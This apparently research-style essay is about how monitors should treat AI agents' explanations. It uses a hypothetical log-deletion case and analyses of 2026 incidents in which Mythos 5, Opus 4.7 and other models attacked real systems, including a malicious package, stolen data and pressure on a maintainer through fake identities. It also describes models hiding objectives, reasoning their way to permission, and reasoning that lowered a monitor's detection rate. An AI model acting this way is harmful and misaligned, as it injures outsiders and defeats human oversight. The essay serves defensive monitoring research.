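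Li and colleagues used a much simpler procedure called self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. None of the conversations involved a hidden objective. Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it secret. The score for detecting hidden objectives by questioning the model rose from 0 to 0.98. This score combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. False admissions were between 0% and 1%. These figures imply that the model admitted about 97% of hidden objectives, which puts it in the bottom row of the table.

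That result has limits. The model admitted to objectives it had been given whether or not it had acted on them, so a monitor would still have to check what the model did. The model could also reread those objectives in its instructions, whereas a motive acquired in training might be harder to report. Finally, the method conveys what the model believes, which may not be true. When Li and colleagues trained the model on hard questions and rewarded admissions that matched the facts but contradicted its beliefs, most of the gain in honesty disappeared.

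In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep the reporter separate from the model that does the work. They trained a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers, then is switched on so the model can review its answer and give a verdict. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its scoring system and to deny doing so. The model admitted to none of its bad responses without the extra weights, but with them it flagged 96.6% of the bad responses and cleared 95.3% of the good ones. In the log server case, those rates would raise a suspicion of 7.9% to 64% after a flag, or lower it to 0.3% after a clean review.

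An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same responses caught only 46.1% of the bad ones. The gap suggests that the trained reviewer used information that an outside reader lacked, although the ordinary model also lacked the training in reviewing. The method was poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had covered them, possibly because a model can make up a number without registering that it is false. In some reviews, the reviewer also described the cheating accurately but argued that it was legitimate in this case and passed it, so a monitor should read the review and not just the verdict.

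All three sets of figures come from models in which researchers had induced misbehaviour by prompting or training. Nobody knows whether the rates would hold for an agent that had developed its own reason to hide something.

### Wording, audience and consequences

The same agent may admit or deny something depending on how the monitor asks. Li and colleagues found that their model disclosed more when they started with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. Starting with a broad question about secret objectives led to more denials and refusals. Asking whether the model had followed its rules worked better than asking whether it had done harm, partly because some of the hidden objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

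Models also tend to give flattering answers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of how often they would behave harmfully were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Asking which of two situations was more likely to make them behave harmfully worked better than asking for a rate, with a correlation of 0.22 instead of 0.04. A monitor could ask the agent on the log server which of its actions that day was hardest to justify, rather than whether it had done anything wrong.

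There is less evidence about how the audience affects an agent's honesty. In tests by Shan and colleagues, agents completed the hidden task more often when the questions seemed to come from an intern than when they came from a formal monitor. This is a difference in behaviour, not honesty, but it shows that agents can respond to who seems to be asking.

The main reason to distrust a system's denial is that the consequences it expects may influence its answer, and an operator can test for this. Shkolnikov uses the example of a model that may have traded on inside information. If it did trade, a false denial would protect its gains, but if it didn't, a false admission would bring it no benefit. A model that tends to answer falsely only when it would benefit is probably responding to the benefit, while one that errs equally in both cases may just be inaccurate. In the log server case, an operator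 could also ask the agent about many harmless deletions. If it misreports those just as often, a false answer about the logs is weaker evidence of concealment.

Confession training tries to remove the consequences of confessing, but an operator may want to act on what a confession reveals. If confessions led to penalties in later training, models would again have an incentive to deny what they did.

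### Asking several copies

A monitor can restart several copies of an agent from the same point in the record and question each one separately. Matching answers from the copies are less persuasive than matching stories from human suspects, who would struggle to invent the same lie independently. The copies have the same weights and the same record, so they may well invent the same lie, or make the same mistake, without any coordination.

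Suppose guilty agents are 0.8 times as likely as innocent ones to blame a full disk. One such answer lowers the monitor's estimated probability of guilt from 7.9% to 6.4%. If ten copies of the agent give the same answer and the monitor counts each as new evidence, the estimate falls to 0.9%. But if one copy's answer almost guarantees that the others will say the same, the correct figure is still close to 6.4%.

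Disagreement is more informative, though it doesn't prove dishonesty. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model says it has secretly chosen a number from 1 to 10. If runs are identical until the model has to reveal the number, but then produce different numbers, the model cannot have settled on one beforehand. Similarly, if copies of the server agent give four different reasons for the deletion, the record before they answer does not determine which reason they give, and the monitor should give little weight to any one of them.

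Repeated questioning still helps filter out random inventions. Li and colleagues ran each interrogation ten times and counted a detail only if it appeared in at least half of the runs. Repetition does not filter out a story that every copy is likely to tell. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 an innocent cover story, it mentioned that story in 97–100% of runs under one method of questioning. If all ten copies of the server agent mention an alarm at 14:05, the monitor has good reason to look for that alarm, but their agreement does not confirm that it occurred.

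## Testing a stated belief by changing the facts: the 2026 hacking incidents

A monitor that questions many copies of the server agent is still relying on what the agent says. An operator can also change the facts and watch what the agent does. If the agent says it deleted the logs because the disk was full, the operator can restart it from just before the deletion, with the record edited to show a half-empty disk. If the agent acted for the reason it gave, it should now leave the logs alone. A new run of a model from a point in a recorded transcript, often with one fact changed, is called a replay.

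Suppose an innocent agent would still delete the logs in 5% of such replays, and an agent with something to hide would do so in 80%. A deletion then has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises suspicion from 7.9% to 58%. If the agent leaves the logs alone, suspicion falls to 1.8%. The rates are invented, but neither update depends on the agent being honest about its motive.

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replays to investigate attacks by AI agents on real targets. Some agents had explained their actions by writing that they believed the targets were simulated, and one wrote that it believed it had permission.

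### The account that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins that happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the player has to find data hidden on a target machine. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

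Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and took and deleted user data. An unnamed internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its target had shut down. The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it less closely. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

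In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this account and conceded that it had drawn firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

A sincere mistake about the target would be an innocent cause, like the full disk on the log server, while a willingness to carry on even if outsiders might get hurt would be a guilty one. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. A mistaken model would write that, but so would a model that leaned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

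### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

If a belief explains an action, changing the belief should change the action. A useful replay therefore has to measure both the belief and the action. If the action stays the same, the belief may not have mattered, or the model may have overlooked the changed facts.

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from two points, one where the model was exploring what it could reach and a later one where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Anthropic edited the preceding results to look more like the real internet or more like a simulation, then let the model continue for five turns.

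The edits changed what the model wrote. At the later point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, which rose to 88% when it saw evidence that the target was real. But the model took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of replays whichever evidence it saw. At the earlier point, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, and again the evidence made no clear difference. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

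These figures rule out the simplest version of the model's explanation, in which Mythos 5 acted only when it saw no chance that the target was real and always wrote down any doubt. At the later point, when it had evidence that the target was real, it expressed no doubt in only 12% of replays but acted in about 45%. In at least 33% of replays, then, it wrote that the target might be real and acted anyway.

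A model could write that a target might be real, think it unlikely and continue. Anthropic therefore also tried a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so, so its belief did make some difference. Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to stop when it was certain that the target was real, but not when it only had good reason to suspect so. That is worse than an honest mistake, though not as bad as attacking people it knew to be real.

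At the end of some replays, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might 10% of the time with no added evidence, 17% with evidence that the setting was real and 3% with evidence that it was a simulation. These estimates are imprecise and combine replays from both points, so they are not directly comparable with the 88%. But they suggest the model expressed doubt more readily in its reasoning than in its answers.

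Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued the attack largely because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic replayed the record with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, it stopped in 90% of replays. With one turn of its own activity after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal research model incidents. An agent's action may therefore have a cause that is neither its stated reason nor a hidden plan, and the agent would be unlikely to mention that cause when asked.

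### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 gave a different explanation. Its reasoning described the company as real, and when Anthropic asked at various points whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said, 75% of the time, that it had authorisation. It usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

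If this explanation is right, more evidence that the company was real should make no difference, because the model already accepted that, but evidence that the model had no permission should make it stop. Anthropic tested both predictions.

| What Anthropic added to the record | Only read data or pages | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
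| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both predictions held, so Opus 4.7's account of itself is much more credible than Mythos 5's. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because a notice that forbids access is an instruction as well as a fact. A model that had never taken permission into account might still follow the latest instruction, as Mythos 5 usually did when the reminder about scope came last. The banner is better evidence than the operator's note because it came from the company's system, which had no authority to give the model orders.

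Even if the model believed it had permission, it had little reason to. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it was allowed to attack it, in only 1.5% of replays. When the model claimed authorisation and Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. A replay can show that a belief guided an action, but not that the belief was reasonable. An agent that deletes logs because it thinks nobody needs them would pass the same kind of test, even if it had no good reason to think so.

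### A model that stopped

Late in its transcript, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions at a time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs.

The reason the model gave for stopping was accurate but incomplete. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other details look fake, so seeing a real company was necessary. But it was far from sufficient, and what the model wrote next mattered more. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model backed off every time. It never backed off when the opening was a statement that the internet was a simulation, and it backed off 14% of the time when the opening was neutral.

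How reassuring the 5.5% is depends on whether the model's decisions to continue were linked, which Anthropic could not determine. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within about 120 actions. If a run that continued once would nearly always continue again, it might have gone on indefinitely. In either case, a monitor that saw only the original transcript would have overestimated how cautious the model was.

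Another replay tested why the model had gone so far. Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that change, the model gave up in every run within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. In replays that began later, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs. The model would stop when it had an acceptable way out, but was less likely to once it had begun looking for another route to the goal.

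### Whether the evidence supported the belief

Replays test whether a belief affected what a model did. Anthropic used a different test to find out whether Mythos 5 had good grounds for believing it was in a simulation. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address the question in 27%.

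The comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original did not. But even excluding the cases where the original took no view, it still read the evidence as real less than 2% of the time. The original run also had a legitimate reason to lean towards believing it was in a simulation, because its instructions stated that it had no internet access. That reason should have weakened as the evidence mounted. A model that began 99% sure it was in a simulation, and then saw ten independent results each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should have ended up 91% sure that the internet was real.

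The internal research model showed a milder version of the same bias. It spent a long stretch of its transcript testing whether the internet was real. It judged that 31% of the evidence suggested the internet was real, while a separate copy judged that 66% did. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

Mythos 5's answers also changed in ways that the evidence does not explain. Just after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions could affect real systems. That share then fell to about 15%, and was close to zero by the time it published the package. It rose back to about 40% after the system compacted the transcript, replacing the record of earlier work with a summary to save space, even though nothing in the outside world had changed at that moment.

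The answers depended on the audience too. When Anthropic presented its question as a private note that no operator would read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Admissions were slightly less common just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% against 17%). Anthropic considers neither effect large. A private answer is not necessarily the true one, since a model might hedge more when less depends on its answer. But the facts were the same whether or not the question was private, so something else was affecting what the model said.

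The clearest sign of trouble was that when Anthropic pointed out that the model's admissions did not fit its actions, the model usually changed the admissions. If the model allowed some chance of real harm, such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The question contained no new information about the target, but in 56% of cases the model took the admission back and insisted that it was certainly in a simulation. It stopped or narrowed its plans in only 7%. In one exchange it had put the chance that the target was real at 5%, and when challenged it called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

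Not every model reacts like this. When Anthropic asked the internal research model whether its reading of the evidence had been biased, it acknowledged at least some bias every time, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind, concluding that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged bias in about 23% of answers about its own transcript. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged bias nearly every time when asked about the same transcript, but they were judging another model's actions, which may be easier to criticise than their own.

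### Translating internal activity into text

Replays and questions examine only a model's behavior. Anthropic also looked for signs that the models' activations were inconsistent with what the models said, using two tools that translate activations into language. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent. The simpler template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

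In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment a simulation without hedging, the template lens detected traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, versus 8.2% in comparison text. Because these traces were only about 1.4 times as common where Anthropic suspected hidden doubt, a single trace is very weak evidence of such doubt.

The autoencoder gave more striking results. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real when the nearby text did not. Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these (4%), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, such as the model "building a justification for continuing".

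Anthropic points out that that last phrase has an innocent reading. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were a simulation, and it probably would have continued, so the description may simply summarise the text. The internal research model allowed a better comparison. Anthropic asked it whether it would go on if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was not real. The autoencoder found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The difference is in the expected direction, but the autoencoder found no such signs in the other 200 answers where the model continued.

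Autoencoders can also make things up, so a monitor that used one to check an agent's explanation would be comparing two accounts that could both be wrong. Anthropic called its autoencoder results inconclusive on their own, and gave them some weight mainly because they agreed with the evidence from questioning. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, but that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools of this kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

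### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic then ran its own monitors over the transcripts. One of them, built on the model Opus 4.8, reviews agents' work after the fact and reads their reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that this monitor would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

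Anthropic's monitors also flag about 1% of its ordinary internal traffic. The two rates may not measure the same thing, but if they are comparable, this monitor flagged a long attack on real systems about as often as it flags routine work, so a flag would have carried almost no information. The monitor could catch about half of the bad actions without the reasoning, but seeing the reasoning made it miss at least 98% of those. The comparison did not include harmless transcripts, so it does not show how many extra false alarms the monitor would raise without the reasoning.

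In the internal research model's transcript, however, the reasoning helped the monitor. The monitor flagged the transcript only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. It did not flag any of the commands or results themselves, possibly because the harm was hard to see in them. Removing the reasoning would therefore have removed the only evidence the monitor acted on. The monitor also flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. That model's reasoning openly described its target as real.

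The monitor in Claude Code, which never reads an agent's prose, shows the same contrast. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the internal research model's transcript looked unusually like a normal exercise, and the monitor has instructions not to block those. Hiding an agent's reasoning therefore protects a monitor from bad excuses only when the actions look bad by themselves.

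All of these monitors were run on the incidents after Anthropic knew what had happened. Its newer live monitors, designed to detect agents breaking out of their test environments, reliably caught the behaviour, which is unsurprising because Anthropic built them after the incidents.

### The AISI case

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate set of tests, consisting of 122 runs of a security exercise. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

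AISI deliberately gave the agent internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and switched off the safeguards that block hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the exercise only by going outside the intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the attacks, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed. AISI was more careful than Anthropic about the agent's beliefs. In its first report, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that the evidence so far was mixed.

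AISI and Anthropic each published an assessment of this case on 23 October. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, examined the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in which it acted outside the intended scope. Anthropic's verdict was harsher than its first account of its own incidents. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company called the behaviour severe.

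AISI's full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describes replays that begin with the attack already under way. The investigators edited the summary the agent had of its earlier work to include up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and simulated everything the agent tried to do. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

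With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true chance of its stopping was probably no higher than about 11%. When the investigators added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%), although with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

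These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from following its original route. One likely reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had seen, whereas AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary. Anthropic's test with the reminder suggests that placement matters a great deal. Another possible reason is that AISI's replays began after the model had already taken several steps against the maintainer. In both investigations, though, an instruction was more effective than evidence at stopping the model.

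Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and actions remained for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Evidence with a likelihood ratio of one

AISI's investigators also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used these more than any other model they tested. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file of settings for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers often use such assistants and keep the same file. The file was about as likely to be there whether the maintainer was a human or an AI agent,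 so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

In other arguments, the model overlooked its own part in producing the evidence. In 21% of answers, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 34%, it reasoned that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because an exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In about 1%, it treated agreement between independent sources about dates as a sign of a well-made simulation, when such agreement is evidence that the world is real.

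All of the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. If Mythos 5 were simply reasoning badly, some of its errors should have favored the opposite conclusion. It also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The investigators concluded that it used a form of motivated reasoning, probably to finish its task. They lacked access to details of its training, so their evidence about the cause is indirect.

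A monitor can apply this test without replays by estimating how likely each fact the agent cites would be if the agent's conclusion were false. If most of the facts would be equally likely, and the remaining errors all favour the agent, a long list of reasons should not lower suspicion.

### Reasons for holding back

The same report includes a broader test of 100 simulated exercises, which measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

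A monitor can also learn from the models' reasons for not attacking, which these rates do not capture. When GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and the three newest Claude models held back, they mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's clean record is therefore less reassuring, because the model might attack if those obstacles were removed. A replay could test this stated reason too, by removing the obstacle and changing nothing else.

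### What a replay cannot settle

The most awkward problem is that a replay of an attack on a real target has to use a simulated one, so a model that writes that nothing around it is real is right. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found severely harmful actions in 82% of Mythos 5's runs, 31% of Opus 5's and 33% of Mythos 5.1's. In every harmful run, the model had stated that the systems, or the people it was dealing with, were fake. These results alone don't show how many of those statements were excuses and how many were accurate observations.

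Newer models make the problem worse. In 89% of its runs in AISI's broader test, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the replays. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, think that this awareness may have driven some of its behaviour but does not remove their concern. Astra often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as authorisation. Such a message would be a poor reason to attack somebody, whether or not the setting was simulated.

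Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. The newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's tests, but they more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so the investigators could not say how much of the improvement was real. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is not strong evidence that it is in one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* cites OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained this kind of reasoning, even though the work was real.

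A replay also includes everything the agent did before the replay's starting point. If the agent has already taken several harmful steps, it may continue because of them, and the replay will then understate how much the changed fact would have mattered earlier. Replaying one model's transcript with another model is even less informative, because the second model has to continue from actions it might never have taken.

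Both teams used AI models to classify thousands of outputs, which adds measurement errors, and Anthropic could not check all the outputs by hand. It is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both conditions. That favours replays, which compare conditions. Even so, Anthropic says it trusts replays less than models' reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting the latter. This preference is surprising, given that the company had taken a model's reasoning at face value and had to retract its conclusion.

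Finally, a replay tests only the fact someone thought to change. The guilty agent described earlier, which waits for a full disk before it deletes the logs, would leave them alone in a replay with a half-empty disk, just as an innocent agent would. A better test would keep the disk full and remove the entries the agent might want to hide, to see whether it still deleted the logs. But the agent has deleted the original logs, so the operator would need another way to get some idea of what those entries were.

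## What a monitor should do with an explanation

Replays suit a serious incident that investigators can study at length. A monitor that reviews thousands of actions needs a routine it can apply to each flag in a few minutes. The one below uses an explanation mainly as a guide to what to check:

1. Score the action before reading the explanation.
2. Read the explanation and score the action again.
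3. If the score has fallen, list the factual claims responsible.
4. Check those claims against sources that the system could not have altered.
5. Lower suspicion for claims that the check confirms, raise it for claims that it refutes, and change little for claims that nobody can check.

Financial auditors work under a similar rule. They sometimes predict a figure in a company's accounts from other data. For example, the number of employees and their fixed rates of pay give a close estimate of the payroll. If the reported figure is far from the estimate, the auditor asks the company's managers why, although the managers may have misstated it themselves. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), the British edition of International Standard on Auditing 520, says the auditor must question the managers and also obtain evidence relevant to their answers. If the managers have no explanation,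 or their explanation is inadequate given the evidence, the auditor may need to do further tests.

The American rule, the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, also requires auditors to corroborate managers' answers. They must do more work when the answers are implausible, imprecise, short on detail or inconsistent with other evidence.

### Scoring the action twice

The monitor should first score the action using only the user's instructions, the agent's commands and the server's output, with the agent's reasoning, comments and messages hidden. It should also list the innocent causes it can think of and the traces each would leave. For the deleted logs, the causes might include a full disk, a scheduled clean-up and a mistyped file path.

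*When Judgment Counts* (Bell and Wright, 1997) gives auditors the same advice. A manager's explanation can stop auditors from considering other causes, and a plausible but wrong one can lead them to do a lot of unnecessary testing. The list of possible explanations should probably be short, though. *Analytical Procedures* (Thibodeau, Rose and colleagues, 2019) cites research from outside accounting which suggests that producing many explanations can make biases worse.

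Saving the first score is safer than relying on memory. The Journal of Accountancy's *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (2019) describes an experiment by Billy Brewster on auditors who listened carefully to a client but didn't understand the client's business well. They later recalled the client's lies instead of the facts they had worked out themselves.

Scoring an action before reading the explanation shows how much the explanation changed the score, though the reviewer can still be persuaded, as the study of news headlines showed. For the deleted logs, suspicion should go from 7.9% to 7.8% after the unchecked claim about the disk. If a monitor's score falls to 2%, it has treated the claim almost as a fact. The same comparison would have revealed the problem with Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning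 and about 50% when it could not.

If the monitor's suspicion score rises after it reads the explanation, the monitor can usually act on the new score at once, because an innocent agent rarely has a reason to invent an admission. If the score falls, the monitor should keep the original score until somebody has checked the claims. An operator that has measured how rarely a system lies after misbehaving can relax this rule and give unchecked claims more weight.

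An AI monitor should give the two scores in separate conversations, so that the first does not influence the second. To find which claims caused a fall in the score, the operator can remove one claim at a time and ask a fresh copy of the monitor for a score. If the score is 2% with the whole explanation and 7% without the sentence about the disk, the operator should check that sentence first.

### Which claims to check, and where

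An explanation usually mixes facts with opinions and motives. The server agent might say that the disk was 99% full, that the logs were the largest files on it, that nobody needed them and that it wanted to keep the website running.

| Claim | Where to check | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The disk was 99% full | Disk readings stored on another machine | Suspicion falls to 1.2% or rises to 97% |
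| Ordinary traffic had filled it | Records of which program wrote which files | If the agent filled the disk, the excuse is worth much less |
| The logs were the largest files | The file list in the last backup | If they were small, a full disk does not explain why the agent chose them |
| Nobody needed the logs | The server's owner | This mostly concerns the agent's judgement, not its motive |
| The agent wanted to keep the website running | No direct source | Little, unless the motive implies something that can be checked |

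A claim can be true and still explain only part of an action. According to Bell and Wright, many auditors who settle on a wrong explanation could easily reject it by asking whether it accounts for the whole discrepancy. If an agent deletes 200 gigabytes and says it needed to free 5, it has explained only a small part of what it did. Auditors also miss errors when they consider one account at a time, so a monitor should ask whether the same explanation fits the other odd actions in the session.

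How far a confirmation should lower suspicion depends on whether the agent could have faked it. An agent with administrator access could edit a disk reading stored on the server. If guilty agents whose disks were not full fake a full reading half the time, a confirmation lowers suspicion only to 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for a record they cannot edit. If they always succeed, a confirmation leaves suspicion at 7.8%.

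Auditors have the same concern about records that a company prepares itself. The FRC standard notes that information may be more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company, and it allows auditors to use managers' own data only if they are satisfied that it was prepared properly. The IAASB, the international board that writes the standard, may soon make the rules stricter. It is taking comments on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) until 15 December 2026. According to the Australian board's summary, the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, where they now only have to consider it, and avoid favouring evidence that supports an explanation over evidence that contradicts it.

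Before looking anything up, the monitor should write down which result would count against the agent. *Auditors' Use of Inconsistent Evidence* (Bedard and Maroney, 1997) cites findings that people struggle to use evidence that conflicts with a proposed explanation, and so may accept false explanations. A reviewer who has already decided that a reading below 90% refutes the claim will find it harder to explain away a reading of 70%.

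### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the monitor can either release the server agent with its access intact or block it until somebody investigates. The operator has set the release threshold at 5%, so at 7.8% the agent stays blocked.

That 5% threshold is right only if releasing a guilty agent costs 19 times as much as blocking an innocent one. At a 5% chance of guilt, releasing and blocking then cost the same on average (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). For example, if blocking an innocent agent costs $100 in lost work, releasing a guilty one would have to cost $1,900.

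When the disk record confirms the agent's claim, as it does about 93% of the time, suspicion falls to 1.2% and the monitor releases the agent. In the other 7% of cases the record refutes the claim, suspicion rises to 97%, and the monitor keeps the agent blocked. The table compares this policy with two that skip the check, over 1,000 deletions that agents attributed to a full disk.

| Policy | Guilty agents released | Innocent agents blocked | Total cost, not counting checks |
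|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 78 | 0 | $148,200 |
| Always block | 0 | 922 | $92,200 |
| Check the disk record, then decide | 11 | 2 | $21,100 |

Checking saves $71,100 compared with always blocking, so each check is worth making if it costs less than about $71. An automatic lookup costs far less than that, while an hour of an engineer's time might cost more.

A check is valuable only if it could change the decision. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor would release the agent if it didn't check, and releasing a guilty agent would cost $900. The check would still be worth about $60, because it would reveal most of the guilty agents the monitor would otherwise release. A monitor that checks only the cases above its threshold would miss this benefit.

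The disk check loses its value when the stakes are much higher. If releasing a guilty agent cost $100,000, the threshold would be about 0.1%. Even a suspicion of 1.2% would be too high, so the monitor would block the agent whatever the disk record showed. It would need stronger evidence to release the agent, such as a copy of the deleted logs. If releasing a guilty agent cost only $100, the check would be worth about $6.50.

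### How auditors handle plausible but wrong explanations

Auditors have long had rules about corroboration, but experiments suggest that many don't follow them. *Analytical Procedures and Audit Planning Decisions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) describes an experiment in which Steven Glover, James Jiambalvo and Jane Kennedy gave 67 practising auditors a hypothetical client with an unexpected change in its accounts. The client's managers had an explanation for the change, and the auditors could revise their plans for testing the accounts.

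When there was little corroboration, only 25% of the auditors revised their plans if the managers had no explicit incentive to misstate the results, while 56% increased their planned tests if the managers had one. These percentages are imprecise because the study had four groups, with about 17 auditors in each if the groups were equal. Even so, more than 40% of the auditors planned no extra tests when they saw a strange figure and a weakly supported explanation from managers with a clear motive to mislead.

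Reviewers of AI agents are more like the auditors who saw no incentive, and may do worse, because the case file seldom includes an agent's motive.

Other research has found the same problem. The Journal of Accountancy review cites a study in which as many as a third of auditors may not always have corroborated what clients told them. It also cites a survey of two decades of research, which found that even experienced auditors stop looking when a client's explanation seems plausible and tend to give it too much weight compared with other evidence.

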